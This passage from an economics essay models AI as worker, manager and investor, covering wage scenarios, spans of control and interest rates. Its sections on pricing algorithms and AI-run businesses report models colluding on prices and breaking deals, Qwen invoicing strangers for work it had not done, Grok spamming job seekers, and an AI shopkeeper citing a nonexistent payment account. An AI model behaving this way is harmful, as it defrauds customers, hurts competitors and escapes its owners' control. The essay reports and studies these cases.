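Managers in this model lose their jobs in the same way as other office workers. Everyone in a group earns the same wage, so the model does not distinguish a chief executive from a sales clerk. But in the US data that Korinek and colleagues use, 28 percent of sales and office staff who find a job after unemployment leave cognitive work, compared with 10 percent of managers and professionals. Whether the losses appear as lower pay or unemployment depends on how quickly wages adjust. If wages in cognitive jobs could fall at once in the extreme scenario, they would drop by 42 percent and unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 percent.

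In place of saving decisions, this model uses a fixed schedule in which the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital. Korinek and colleagues test other values of this response, and in the extreme scenario the assumed value determines whether AI raises or lowers the average wage. With a response of 1 percent, the average wage in 2030 is 9 percent lower than without AI. With the baseline response of 3 percent it is 10 percent higher, and with unlimited capital at an unchanged price it is 30 percent higher.

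An Euler equation would change the extreme scenario considerably. A household that expects to be much richer next year wants to consume more now, and saves only if the return is high. With the logarithmic preferences of the business cycle model, the return on capital has to rise by one percentage point for each additional point of consumption growth. If consumption grew as fast as output in that scenario, the household would demand a return of roughly 20 percent, compared with 8.3 percent in the model. The economists acknowledge leaving the equation out and expect that including it could raise the return substantially.

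### Wages when machines can do everything

The scenarios stop in 2030 and leave physical work to people. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study what happens when AI can do everything people can, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do steadily more demanding tasks as computing power grows.

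Their production function is easy to work through with σ at 0.5. Suppose the economy has one unit of labor and three of capital, each unit equally productive in any task it can do, and TFP is one. If machines can do a fraction Φ of all tasks,

Y = 1 / [Φ²/3 + (1−Φ)²]

| Tasks that machines can do (Φ) | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
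| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 70% | 3.95 | 1.40 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

Wages rise at first because machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest, where they are scarce. Once more than half the tasks are automated, wages fall because too many people compete for the remaining ones. When 75 percent are automated, an extra person is worth no more than an extra machine, even though machines still can't do the other quarter. Automating more tasks after that changes neither output nor wages.

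Capital accumulation can reverse the fall in wages. If the economy in the last row has nine units of capital instead of three while machines still do 75 percent of tasks, output is 8 and the wage is 4. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Once machines can do all tasks, however, the wage returns to 1 no matter how much capital the household accumulates.

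In their simulations, output grows about 2 percent a year and wages rise if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output growth settles at 18 percent a year. With a five-year transition, wages collapse after about three years. In a fourth simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail of tasks remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again.

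Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches what looks like a more cheerful conclusion about pay. Restrepo, who discloses a seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at its current level without holding growth back. Decision making is among the possible bottlenecks, and judicial work and hospitality are among the supplementary examples. With enough computing power, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, though people may continue to do it alongside them. When all work is of this kind, output becomes

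Y = v (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate everything people do, and v is the output from one unit of computing. People's output now adds to that of computers instead of multiplying it. Each worker earns the value of the computing they save, so total wages are vH and the labor share is H/(Q + H). If H and Q are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If Q rises to 9,900, they receive 1 percent, although their total pay is the same. A manager whose judgment takes $40 of computing an hour to replicate earns $40 an hour, however large the firm becomes.

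Restrepo also proves that total wages in this economy are at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could do better by leaving and producing among themselves in the old way. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the starting points differ. Restrepo's economy starts with no computing power, which corresponds to the first row of the table, where people work without machines and earn 1, the same as the final wage. Today's workers are somewhere in the middle rows because they already use a great deal of capital, and they can lose the extra pay that came from being scarce.

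Restrepo's argument also requires labor and computing to be the only scarce resources. If land and energy were scarce too, workers who wanted to leave the AI economy and produce in the old way would have to outbid it for them. When Korinek and Suh add a natural resource in fixed supply to their model, wages peak after about ten years even at the slow pace of automation.

### The decision that stays free

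A task-based model gives a sensible account of AI that performs decision tasks. Suppose managers earn 10 of an economy's 100 units of income, and AI does half of their work at slightly lower cost. Output rises a little, about 5 units of income move from managers to the owners of computers, the labor share falls from 60 to about 55 percent, and displaced managers look for other work.

But someone must also decide who does which task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a representative firm instantly divides all capital and labor among the tasks to maximize profit, and making that decision uses no labor or computing. In an actual company, dividing up the work is a large part of what managers do. Managers in the model are therefore paid for their tasks like any other workers, but the firm has already done the most valuable part of their job.

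Leaving out managers' mistakes can make a model understate the gains from AI. Suppose an economy has two groups of tasks, each accounting for half of spending. Labor is the only input, and the elasticity of substitution between the groups (σ) is 0.5. The best plan puts half the workers in each group. If managers put 60 percent in one and 40 percent in the other, output is 4 percent lower with the same workers and hours. An AI that corrected the plan would raise output by just over 4 percent. In a task-based model, the firm never makes this mistake, so the only gain from the AI is what the firm saves on the planners' pay.

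Task-based models also leave out the decision to use AI at all. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI can affect 30 percent of work, but the scenario assumes that firms use it in only 40 percent of those cases. In practice, that share depends partly on managers who approve budgets, redesign jobs and worry about liability. If AI systems ran the companies and used AI in every possible case, the formula for TFP would give a gain of 8 percent instead of 3. That is an upper limit, because AI would probably not help in some of the unused cases, and the model cannot determine how many of them there are.

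The list of tasks comes from outside the model too. Jones and Tonetti keep it fixed, and treat a GPS-guided tractor as a new way to till the soil, a task that farmers have always done. Korinek and Suh break work into units so small that a new occupation such as prompt engineering only recombines existing units. Korinek and colleagues allow new tasks, but assume a fixed number for each task automated. None of these models includes companies' decisions about what to make and what work that requires.

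In a survey run alongside their scenarios, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do each of eight kinds of work as well as a skilled professional. One was writing routine business emails, and another was running a small online business with no employees, which 52 percent expect to be possible by 2030. For the model, the economists convert the number of items a respondent expects AI to manage into m, the share of work that AI can affect. Each item adds about 7 percentage points. An AI that writes emails and an AI that runs the company therefore have the same effect on GDP in the model, although only the second would choose the company's products, prices and suppliers.

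Korinek and Suh come closest to including a choice about who should decide. They add a separate curve for the tasks that society allows machines to do, which can lie below the curve for what machines are able to do. Priests, judges and lawmakers could stay human for this reason, and a law requiring human company directors would work the same way. By slowing automation, a government could keep wages growing where they would otherwise collapse, but it would eventually give up almost all the output that full automation would make possible. The curve shows which jobs people keep, but in the model a human director and an AI director would still run the same company in the same way, because the market prices of labor and capital determine what the representative firm does.

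In its basic form, the model also does not represent an AI whose aims differ from its owner's. It describes a machine only by b_i, how much of a task the machine completes in an hour. If a purchasing AI favored suppliers that used the same software, an economist could enter the loss as a lower b_i, but would have to know about the favoritism beforehand. Models of hierarchies instead describe who inside a firm assigns the work and what it costs to do so.

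## AI as manager: who assigns the work inside a firm

In a task-based model, the firm divides up its work instantly and at no cost. Economists who study organizations instead assume that managers have limited time and talent, and ask how many people one manager can direct, which is called the manager's span of control. AI could change this number, because a company can run as many copies of a program as it has computers for.

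### Managers with limited time

Robert Lucas put the span of control into a model of a whole economy in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (1978). People differ in managerial talent, x, and each chooses between working for a wage and running a firm. Leaving out capital, and with an exponent of 0.8 for illustration, a firm with n workers produces

y = x n^0.8

Each extra worker adds less than the one before, because the manager's attention is spread more thinly. The manager hires until the last worker adds output worth the wage, and keeps what remains after paying wages. With this exponent, that is a quarter of the total wage bill, so a manager with 20 workers earns five times a worker's wage. A manager who is 10 percent more talented hires 32 workers and earns eight times the wage. Someone with only enough talent to manage four workers would earn the same as a worker, and anyone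 less talented becomes a worker.

Now suppose firms can rent an AI manager, and every copy has the same talent. If a copy costs as much as a worker, each AI manager has four workers. If the price falls to a quarter of the wage, each has one worker, who gets all of the manager's attention and produces 32 percent more than in the group of four. Cheap managers therefore make firms smaller in this model. But one company could own thousands of these small units, and in the model it would be identical to thousands of separate companies.

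Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) describes what managers spend their attention on. Workers deal with ordinary problems and pass the hard ones up to a more knowledgeable colleague, the solver. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, on the same idea: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." In their version of the model, the span of control is

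n = 1 / (h(1−z))

Here z is the share of problems that a worker can solve alone, and h is the share of the solver's time that each question takes. If h is 0.2 and z is 0.75, a worker needs help with one problem in four and takes up 5 percent of the solver's time, so one solver can serve 20 workers. If workers could solve 90 percent of problems alone, one solver could serve 50.

This arrangement raises output without any new people or machines. If the solver can handle 95 percent of problems, the 20 workers complete 19 out of every 20. If all 21 people worked alone, they would complete just under 16. The arrangement also makes pay rise steeply at the top, because an extra percentage point of knowledge is worth 20 times as much in a solver who serves 20 workers as in a person working alone.

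*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) uses a formula of the same form but lets firms choose how much their workers know. In its model, firms hire more knowledgeable workers when each question takes more time.

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) splits a manager's time into routine coordination, which AI can reduce, and judgment, which still needs a person. If each worker takes 5 percent of the manager's time and one percentage point of that is judgment, AI can raise the number of workers per manager from 20 toward a limit of 100. The paper cites a study of more than 3,100 US public companies by Ewens and Giroud, who found that firms cut layers of management after adopting AI. This is consistent with managers supervising more workers, but it does not show that the limit exists. The limit disappears if AI can also supply the judgment.

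### When the solver is software

Ide and Talamàs add AI to Garicano's model as a technology that turns computing power into AI agents. Every agent can solve the same share of problems and can fully replace a person with the same knowledge. An autonomous agent can be a co-worker, which works on problems itself, or a solver, which answers other workers' questions. Firms can put AI agents under a human solver or human workers under an AI solver. They never use AI in both positions, because an AI solver could solve only the problems its AI workers can already solve.

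A human solver with 20 workers has no time for more, but a firm can run 50 copies of an AI solver to help 1,000 workers. Ide and Talamàs assume computing power is so plentiful that some AI agents work alone. An agent that solves 75 percent of problems produces 0.75 units alone, so competition among firms sets its rent at 0.75 units.

With h still at 0.2, a human expert who can solve every problem supervises 20 of these agents. Together they produce 20 units and the rent is 15, so the expert keeps 5 units, compared with 1 from working alone. A person who can solve 75 percent of problems earns 0.75, because an AI agent does the same work for that price.

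The effect on everyone else depends on how much the AI knows. Basic AI knows as much as people who were workers before AI arrived, and advanced AI knows as much as people who were solvers. In their illustrations, Ide and Talamàs set h at 0.5 and spread people's knowledge evenly between zero and one. Solving their equations with these settings gives the wages below, where one unit is the output from one solved problem. The basic AI solves 42.5 percent of problems and the advanced AI 85 percent.

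| Problems a person can solve alone | Wage without AI | Basic autonomous AI | Advanced autonomous AI | Advanced AI that can only advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 50 percent | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 85 percent | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Average wage | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Without AI, the least knowledgeable 76 percent of people are workers and the rest are solvers. When basic AI arrives, the best solvers switch to supervising AI agents. Others move up to take their place, and 47 percent of people become solvers. The remaining workers now get help from less knowledgeable solvers, and the wage at the bottom falls by a quarter.

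Advanced AI has the opposite effect, turning some solvers into workers, because it answers the least knowledgeable workers' questions more cheaply than people did. Only 15 percent of people remain solvers. The least and most knowledgeable people gain, while those who know about as much as the AI lose.

The last column covers AI that can answer questions but cannot do the work itself, for technical or legal reasons. Some computing power goes unused, so the rent on computing power falls to zero and workers who take the AI's advice keep all their output. The average wage is higher than in any other column, but total output is much lower than with autonomous AI. If the economy has enough computing power for three agents per person, output per person is 0.87 with advice alone and 3.26 with advanced autonomous AI. In the autonomous case, the owners of the computers receive 78 percent of output.

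Ide and Talamàs use the distinction between advice and autonomy to reconcile conflicting evidence. Studies of AI assistants, such as one in a customer support center, find that the least skilled workers gain most. But after ChatGPT's release, job postings for entry-level office work fell while postings for executives rose, which fits basic autonomous AI better. They describe the job-posting evidence as non-experimental, so other causes may have contributed.

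The most knowledgeable people's gains also depend on AI having limits. If AI could solve every problem, they would lose as well. If computing power exceeded the supply of work, everyone who knew less than the AI would be unemployed. Like the task-based models, this one leaves out how a company chooses what to make, and it assumes the firm can assign people and AI to the two layers at no cost.

The model assumes that an AI worker knows when it needs help. Actual agents sometimes produce a wrong answer without noticing, so a supervisor has to check finished work too. If checking each problem that an agent claims to have solved takes 2 percent of the supervisor's time, the supervisor in the example can oversee only 15 agents instead of 20. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that organizations need to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors,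 and that this number will probably vary with the task.

### What stops a firm from growing

These models explain how large a team one manager can run, but a company can hire more managers. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a company does a job itself when organizing the work internally costs less than buying the result on the market. Later economists studied why organizing work inside a company is costly. People can pass on only part of what they know, and employees may work less hard when nobody is watching, so companies spend money on supervision and incentives.

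Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to loosen these limits. The agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to design them without a wish to avoid work. What one agent learns on the job can improve every other copy in the company. A larger company would then have lower costs, which would favor a few dominant firms. Hadfield and Koh also cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organizational costs eventually cause a sudden shift from many specialized firms to a few that operate across many industries.

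By Coase's reasoning, however, AI could also make firms smaller, because software that negotiates and monitors contracts would reduce the cost of using markets. Suppose a company makes a part itself because organizing production costs $8, while finding and managing an outside supplier would cost $10. If AI reduces the first cost to $4 and the second to $3, the company will buy the part instead. The effect on firm size therefore depends on which cost falls further.

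Copying also makes mistakes riskier, for the same reason as when pension funds all use one AI system. Suppose 100 branch managers each have a 5 percent chance of accepting a bad contract. If their mistakes are independent, the company can expect about five bad contracts. If the managers are 100 copies of one AI and all receive the same offer, there is a 95 percent chance that none accept it and a 5 percent chance that all do. The average is the same, but only the company using copies risks losing everything at once. Hadfield and Koh cite the 2010 "Flash Crash" as an example of related errors. Automated trading probably worsened the crash, which erased about $1 trillion of market value in 15 minutes.

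They are also unsure that designers can remove the problem of effort. Developers often cannot tell what objective a trained system is pursuing, and AI agents may find ways to cheat that people cannot detect. The company would then still have to pay for supervision.

When both a person and an AI check decisions in such a company, one of them must check last. In a model by Zhong that Hadfield and Koh describe, it should be the one with the higher ratio between the rate of correcting existing errors and the rate of introducing new ones. For example, a person who corrects 60 percent of errors and spoils 2 percent of correct decisions has a ratio of 30, while an AI that corrects 80 percent and spoils 5 percent has a ratio of 16. If 20 percent of the original decisions are wrong, 5.0 percent remain wrong when the person checks last and 6.4 percent when the AI does. If the AI spoiled only 1 percent,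 its ratio would be 80 and it should check last.

### Algorithms that keep prices high

Managers also set prices, and the core model assumes that competition keeps prices down to cost. Emilio Calvano and three colleagues tested this in a 2020 experiment with pricing algorithms. In the main version, two algorithms sold competing products in a simulated market, and in each round both chose at the same time from 15 possible prices. Each stored only the previous round's prices and a running estimate of the long-run profit from each choice. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, less often as the rounds went on.

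Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Their profits typically ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to lower its price, the other responded by lowering its own. Both then gradually returned to high prices.

Hadfield and Koh cite evidence that pricing software has had similar effects in the German gasoline market. They also report a less strategic explanation, in which the algorithms stop experimenting too soon and never discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Regulators would need to know which explanation is right, because a ban on agreements does little against software that keeps prices high only because it learned badly.

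Language models can make explicit agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company. Three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in other simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The simulations had no real customers or competition authorities, but the models had only been told to run a business.

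Macroeconomists can represent the result of such behavior with a markup, the ratio of price to cost. In an economy where workers receive 60 percent of income, a 10 percent markup at all firms reduces their share to 54.5 percent and raises profits to 9.1 percent of income. Economists have to estimate the markup outside the model, and a given markup has the same effect in the model whether executives or algorithms raised the prices.

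### When AI has run actual businesses

Language models have also run real shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which versions of its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. In the first phase, the AI shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It found suppliers for unusual products, but sold metal cubes below cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. Anthropic concluded that it would not have hired Claudius, but expected better tools and models to fix many of the failures.

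For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved about eight requests for leniency toward customers for every one it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash.

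The knowledge-hierarchy model predicts this failure. Cash and Claudius ran on the same AI model, so Cash, the boss, was likely to miss the same problems as Claudius. When an employee proposed fixing the price of onions months in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Newer systems have produced mixed results. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a network of AI agents that runs three small online companies, while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. One company's monthly revenue has grown by 127.7 percent since the purchase, another's is 3 percent lower, and the third is too new to judge. At one company, two agents kept sending the same website update back and forth because neither took responsibility, and one lacked the access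 to do it. The agents could exchange messages instantly but still needed a manager, so the system changed its own rules to have a coordinating agent settle such disputes.

AI models have done worse at starting a business from nothing. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* published the results of 15 real online businesses that AI models had invented and run. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business started with $1,000, and the models could not receive human help or send unsolicited sales messages.

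| Model | Businesses | Total sales | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 1 | $256 |

Astra ranked first because it spent little, not because it sold anything. Most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first 77 hours, so the test is weak evidence of whether the AI-run ones could have succeeded in a year. Simulations can cover longer periods. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, according to Epoch AI, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the final balance, averaged over five runs.

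These experiments can go wrong in ways other than ending with a low balance. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible. The models earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers immediately canceled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam.

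AI has also begun to manage employees. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the products, set the prices and interviewed and hired the staff. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna lost track of the attendance policy it had written. After Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and reassess the employee, Luna recommended dismissal. People at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. By August, the shop had not made a profit.

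Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, which Fortune (2026) describes as protection against relying on an AI's judgment alone. Luna had broad discretion over ordinary decisions, but it was not an independent boss, because people intervened in this decision and bore the legal responsibility.

### What an economy-wide model can include

Some of this fits into a macroeconomic model. The firms in Lucas's model already make up a whole economy, and the model determines how many firms there are, how large they grow and what their managers earn. An economist can add an AI manager that firms can rent and calculate how all three change.

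Garicano's hierarchy determines the level of TFP. In the earlier example, 20 workers and one solver completed 19 units of work. If an AI with the same knowledge took over the solver's job at negligible cost, the former solver could join the workers, and the 21 people would complete 19.95 units, a 5 percent rise in TFP. If the AI could solve every problem, they would complete 21 units, 10.5 percent more than the original 19. Better answers could not raise output further, because every problem would already be solved. Replacing managers in this way therefore raises the level of output once but does not permanently raise its growth rate.

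Most of the failures in the experiments would not show up in economy-wide totals. If the strangers had paid Qwen's false invoices, they would have lost $12,431 and the owner of the business would have gained it. A model with one representative household would record no change, because the household would have paid itself. A model with different households could show the transfer, but it would need a separate assumption about how often AI managers cheat and how often they are caught.

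Legal responsibility is harder to add to the model. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds people liable for harm they could not foresee or prevent. The owner of an AI agent with very general instructions may be in that position. An owner who is not liable has less reason to pay for supervision, so more agents run unsupervised. An economist could include expected legal costs in the rent of an AI manager, but would first have to decide who pays them, because neither the span formula nor the production function determines that.

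Ide and Talamàs's model also has no variable for control. A firm in it can hire an AI solver, turn it into a worker or stop renting it at no cost, and the AI always passes on any answer it has. But a company could come to depend on an AI that handles its contracts, passwords and payroll, so that the owner could no longer replace it without closing for a month. Output, wages and the number of workers per solver could all stay the same until the owner tried to replace it.

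## AI as investor: who chooses how much to save and where capital goes

Investors decide how much of this year's income to save and which companies receive the savings. If they distrust a company's managers, they can sell their shares and put the money elsewhere. In standard models, a household's preferences determine how much it saves, through the Euler equation. The models need no preferences to determine where the savings go, because capital moves to wherever its return is highest.

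Standard macroeconomic models assume that humans decide how much to save and where capital goes, though they seldom state this assumption. In these models, machines and buildings are passive, and their human owners' preferences explain how many of them exist. A truck doesn't influence whether its owner buys a second one. AI fund management weakens the assumption because the software choosing the investments is itself part of the capital stock. The models still work if the software carries out its owner's wishes exactly.

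### The saving rule when growth is fast

When consumption grows at a steady rate, the Euler equation takes a simple form, which economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

The interest rate r is the return on saving after inflation, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The discount rate ρ measures impatience. If ρ is 1 percent, the household values consumption next year about 1 percent less than consumption now. The number θ measures how strongly the household dislikes consuming much more in one year than in another. The logarithmic preferences of the business cycle model correspond to a θ of one.

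The faster consumption grows, the higher the return a household needs before it will save. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 2, growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 5 percent, and growth of 15 percent implies 31 percent.

| Growth in consumption per year | Interest rate if θ = 0.5 | Interest rate if θ = 1 | Interest rate if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 6% | 11% |
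| 15% | 8.5% | 16% | 31% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

An error in θ that does little harm at ordinary growth rates can change the interest rate by more than 20 points at 15 percent growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, report that economists usually choose values equivalent to a θ between 0.5 and 5. Their own estimates, from bond yields and long-term growth forecasts in many countries, average 0.53. Estimates from economies with ordinary growth are weak evidence about how people would save if their incomes doubled every five years.

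The interest rate r also determines how much capital the economy holds. Firms rent capital until its return, net of depreciation, equals r, which gives K/Y = α/(r + δ). With α at one-third and depreciation δ at 5 percent a year, capital is worth 3.3 years of output when r is 5 percent, as in the slow-growing economy, and 0.9 years when r is 31 percent, as in the fast-growing one. The household invests 23 percent of output in the slow-growing economy and only 18.5 percent in the fast-growing one, although the return on saving there is about six times as high.

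Uncertainty weakens the link between growth and interest rates, because people save more as a precaution. If consumption growth has variance V, the rule becomes r = ρ + θg − (θ²/2)V. With θ at 2 and growth that typically differs from its expected value by 2 percentage points, the extra term lowers the rate by less than 0.1 points. If the typical difference is 20 points, it lowers the rate by 8 points, from 31 percent to 23 percent.

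The effect of growth on saving also depends on the kind of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept part of this point. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could be as valuable to a household later, when it is richer, as it is now, so the household would have no reason to save less. For example, a person who expects a cure for a fatal disease to go on sale in ten years has a good reason to save for it.

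Software can already learn to make saving decisions inside a model. In *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), every household in a real business cycle model is an AI agent that learns from experience how much to consume and save. When the researchers gave households different returns on capital, those with low returns learned to spend almost all their wealth each period. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) speeds up training enough to include 200,000 learning households in one run. There is no wedge between what these agents pursue and what the households want, because the researchers write down the households' preferences and reward the agents for satisfying them, whereas no pension fund has such a formula for its members.

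### Reading expectations of AI from interest rates

If the Ramsey rule describes real savers, then interest rates reflect what they expect from AI. Chow and colleagues argue that expecting either fast growth or human extinction would push rates up. Fast growth raises g. Extinction risk works like a higher ρ, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. A 1 percent chance of extinction each year therefore adds about one percentage point to the rate.

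Chow, Halperin and Mazlish draw their evidence mainly from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so the yield is a real interest rate. In their data, real yields are higher when expected growth is higher, but in most of their regressions growth forecasts explain less than a tenth of the variation in yields. In the essay on which their paper builds, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

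Real rates have risen since then. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year US rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what growth of 30 percent would imply. The 10-year rate reached 2.95 percent in December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). With ρ at 1 percent, a rate of 2.95 percent corresponds to growth of 1 percent a year if θ is 2, and 3.7 percent if θ is 0.53.

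These figures rule out a confident expectation of explosive growth over the next decade, but not a sizable chance of it. Suppose investors see a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth and a 10 percent chance of 15 percent growth for ten years. With θ at 2, the interest rate would be 5 percent if investors were certain of slow growth and 31 percent if they were certain of fast growth. The ten-year rate for the mixture is only 6 percent, because a bond's price averages over the cases and the bond is worth almost nothing to its holder in the fast-growth case. A 10 percent chance of explosive growth would therefore raise the rate by about one percentage point, and deficits or central bank policy could do the same.

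Economists disagree about why rates have risen. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for all of 2025, and that many investors see this borrowing as a leading cause. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) blames government deficits, because long-term yields barely moved when AI stocks fell sharply in November.

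Studies of AI news do not support the simple theory either. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that prevails once temporary disturbances have passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in three-day windows around AI news.

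Taken literally, the Ramsey rule implies that interest rates fell after each release because people expected slower consumption growth. With θ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. The same fall in rates could instead mean that the average release lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also consider models in which the fall depends on who owns which assets. If AI enriches people who hold stocks, the savers who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer even as the economy grows. A saver with ρ at 1 percent and θ at 2 who expects to consume half a percent less each year would accept an interest rate of zero.

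Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca. In it, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return on stocks rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. Interest rates can rise instead under different assumptions about ownership. In Maresca (2025), households expect their wealth when transformative AI arrives to determine how much AI labor they control, so they compete to accumulate capital beforehand. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition.

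The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, models workers separately from the owners of capital in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), so the interest rate differs between scenarios. In the report, transformative AI raises the natural rate of interest. But if displaced workers stop buying what the new technology produces, companies eventually stop investing in it, and the rate first rises and then falls below its old level.

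The bond market reflects the preferences of bondholders, who may not be the people deciding how much to build. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) looks at company investment instead. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. Unless their profits grow in proportion, they risk bankruptcy. Their executives are betting on rapid growth, while bond investors accept yields that imply ordinary growth. In the core model, the two groups cannot disagree because both are the representative household.

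### A fund more patient than its owner

An AI fund that decides how much to save adds another set of preferences to the model. Suppose an economy has no growth, capital's share of income (α) is one-third, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and the owner of capital discounts the future at 4 percent. Without growth, the Ramsey rule sets the net return on capital (r) equal to the discount rate (ρ), so the owner accumulates capital until it returns 4 percent after depreciation. Capital is then worth 0.333/(0.04 + 0.05), or 3.7, years of output.

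Suppose the owner hands the decision to an AI fund that acts as if the discount rate were 1 percent, perhaps because its developers trained it to maximize wealth several decades ahead. The fund keeps investing until capital is worth 5.6 years of output (0.333/(0.01 + 0.05)).

| | Owner decides | AI fund decides, long run |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 370 | 680 |
| Output | 100 | 122.5 |
| Investment to replace worn-out capital | 18.5 | 34.0 |
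| Consumption | 81.5 | 88.5 |
| Return on capital | 4% | 1% |

In the long run, output rises by 22 percent and consumption by almost 9 percent, but the owner first has to give up consumption to build the extra 310 units of capital. If the fund immediately raises investment to 27.8 percent of output, the share it needs in the long run, consumption falls from 81.5 to 72.2 and takes almost 24 years to return to 81.5. At the owner's discount rate, a unit of consumption that far away is worth less than 0.4 units today.

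With logarithmic preferences, the owner's loss is equivalent to a permanent 2.1 percent cut in consumption. For someone who actually discounted at 1 percent, the same path would be worth a permanent 4 percent increase. An economist who saw only the path of output and capital could not tell which of the two the fund was serving.

To represent the fund correctly, the economist can add a wedge, τ, to the Ramsey rule:

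r + τ = ρ + θg

In the example, r is 1 percent, ρ is 4 percent and τ is 3 percentage points. The wedge works like a subsidy for saving, except that the owner did not ask for it and bears the cost.

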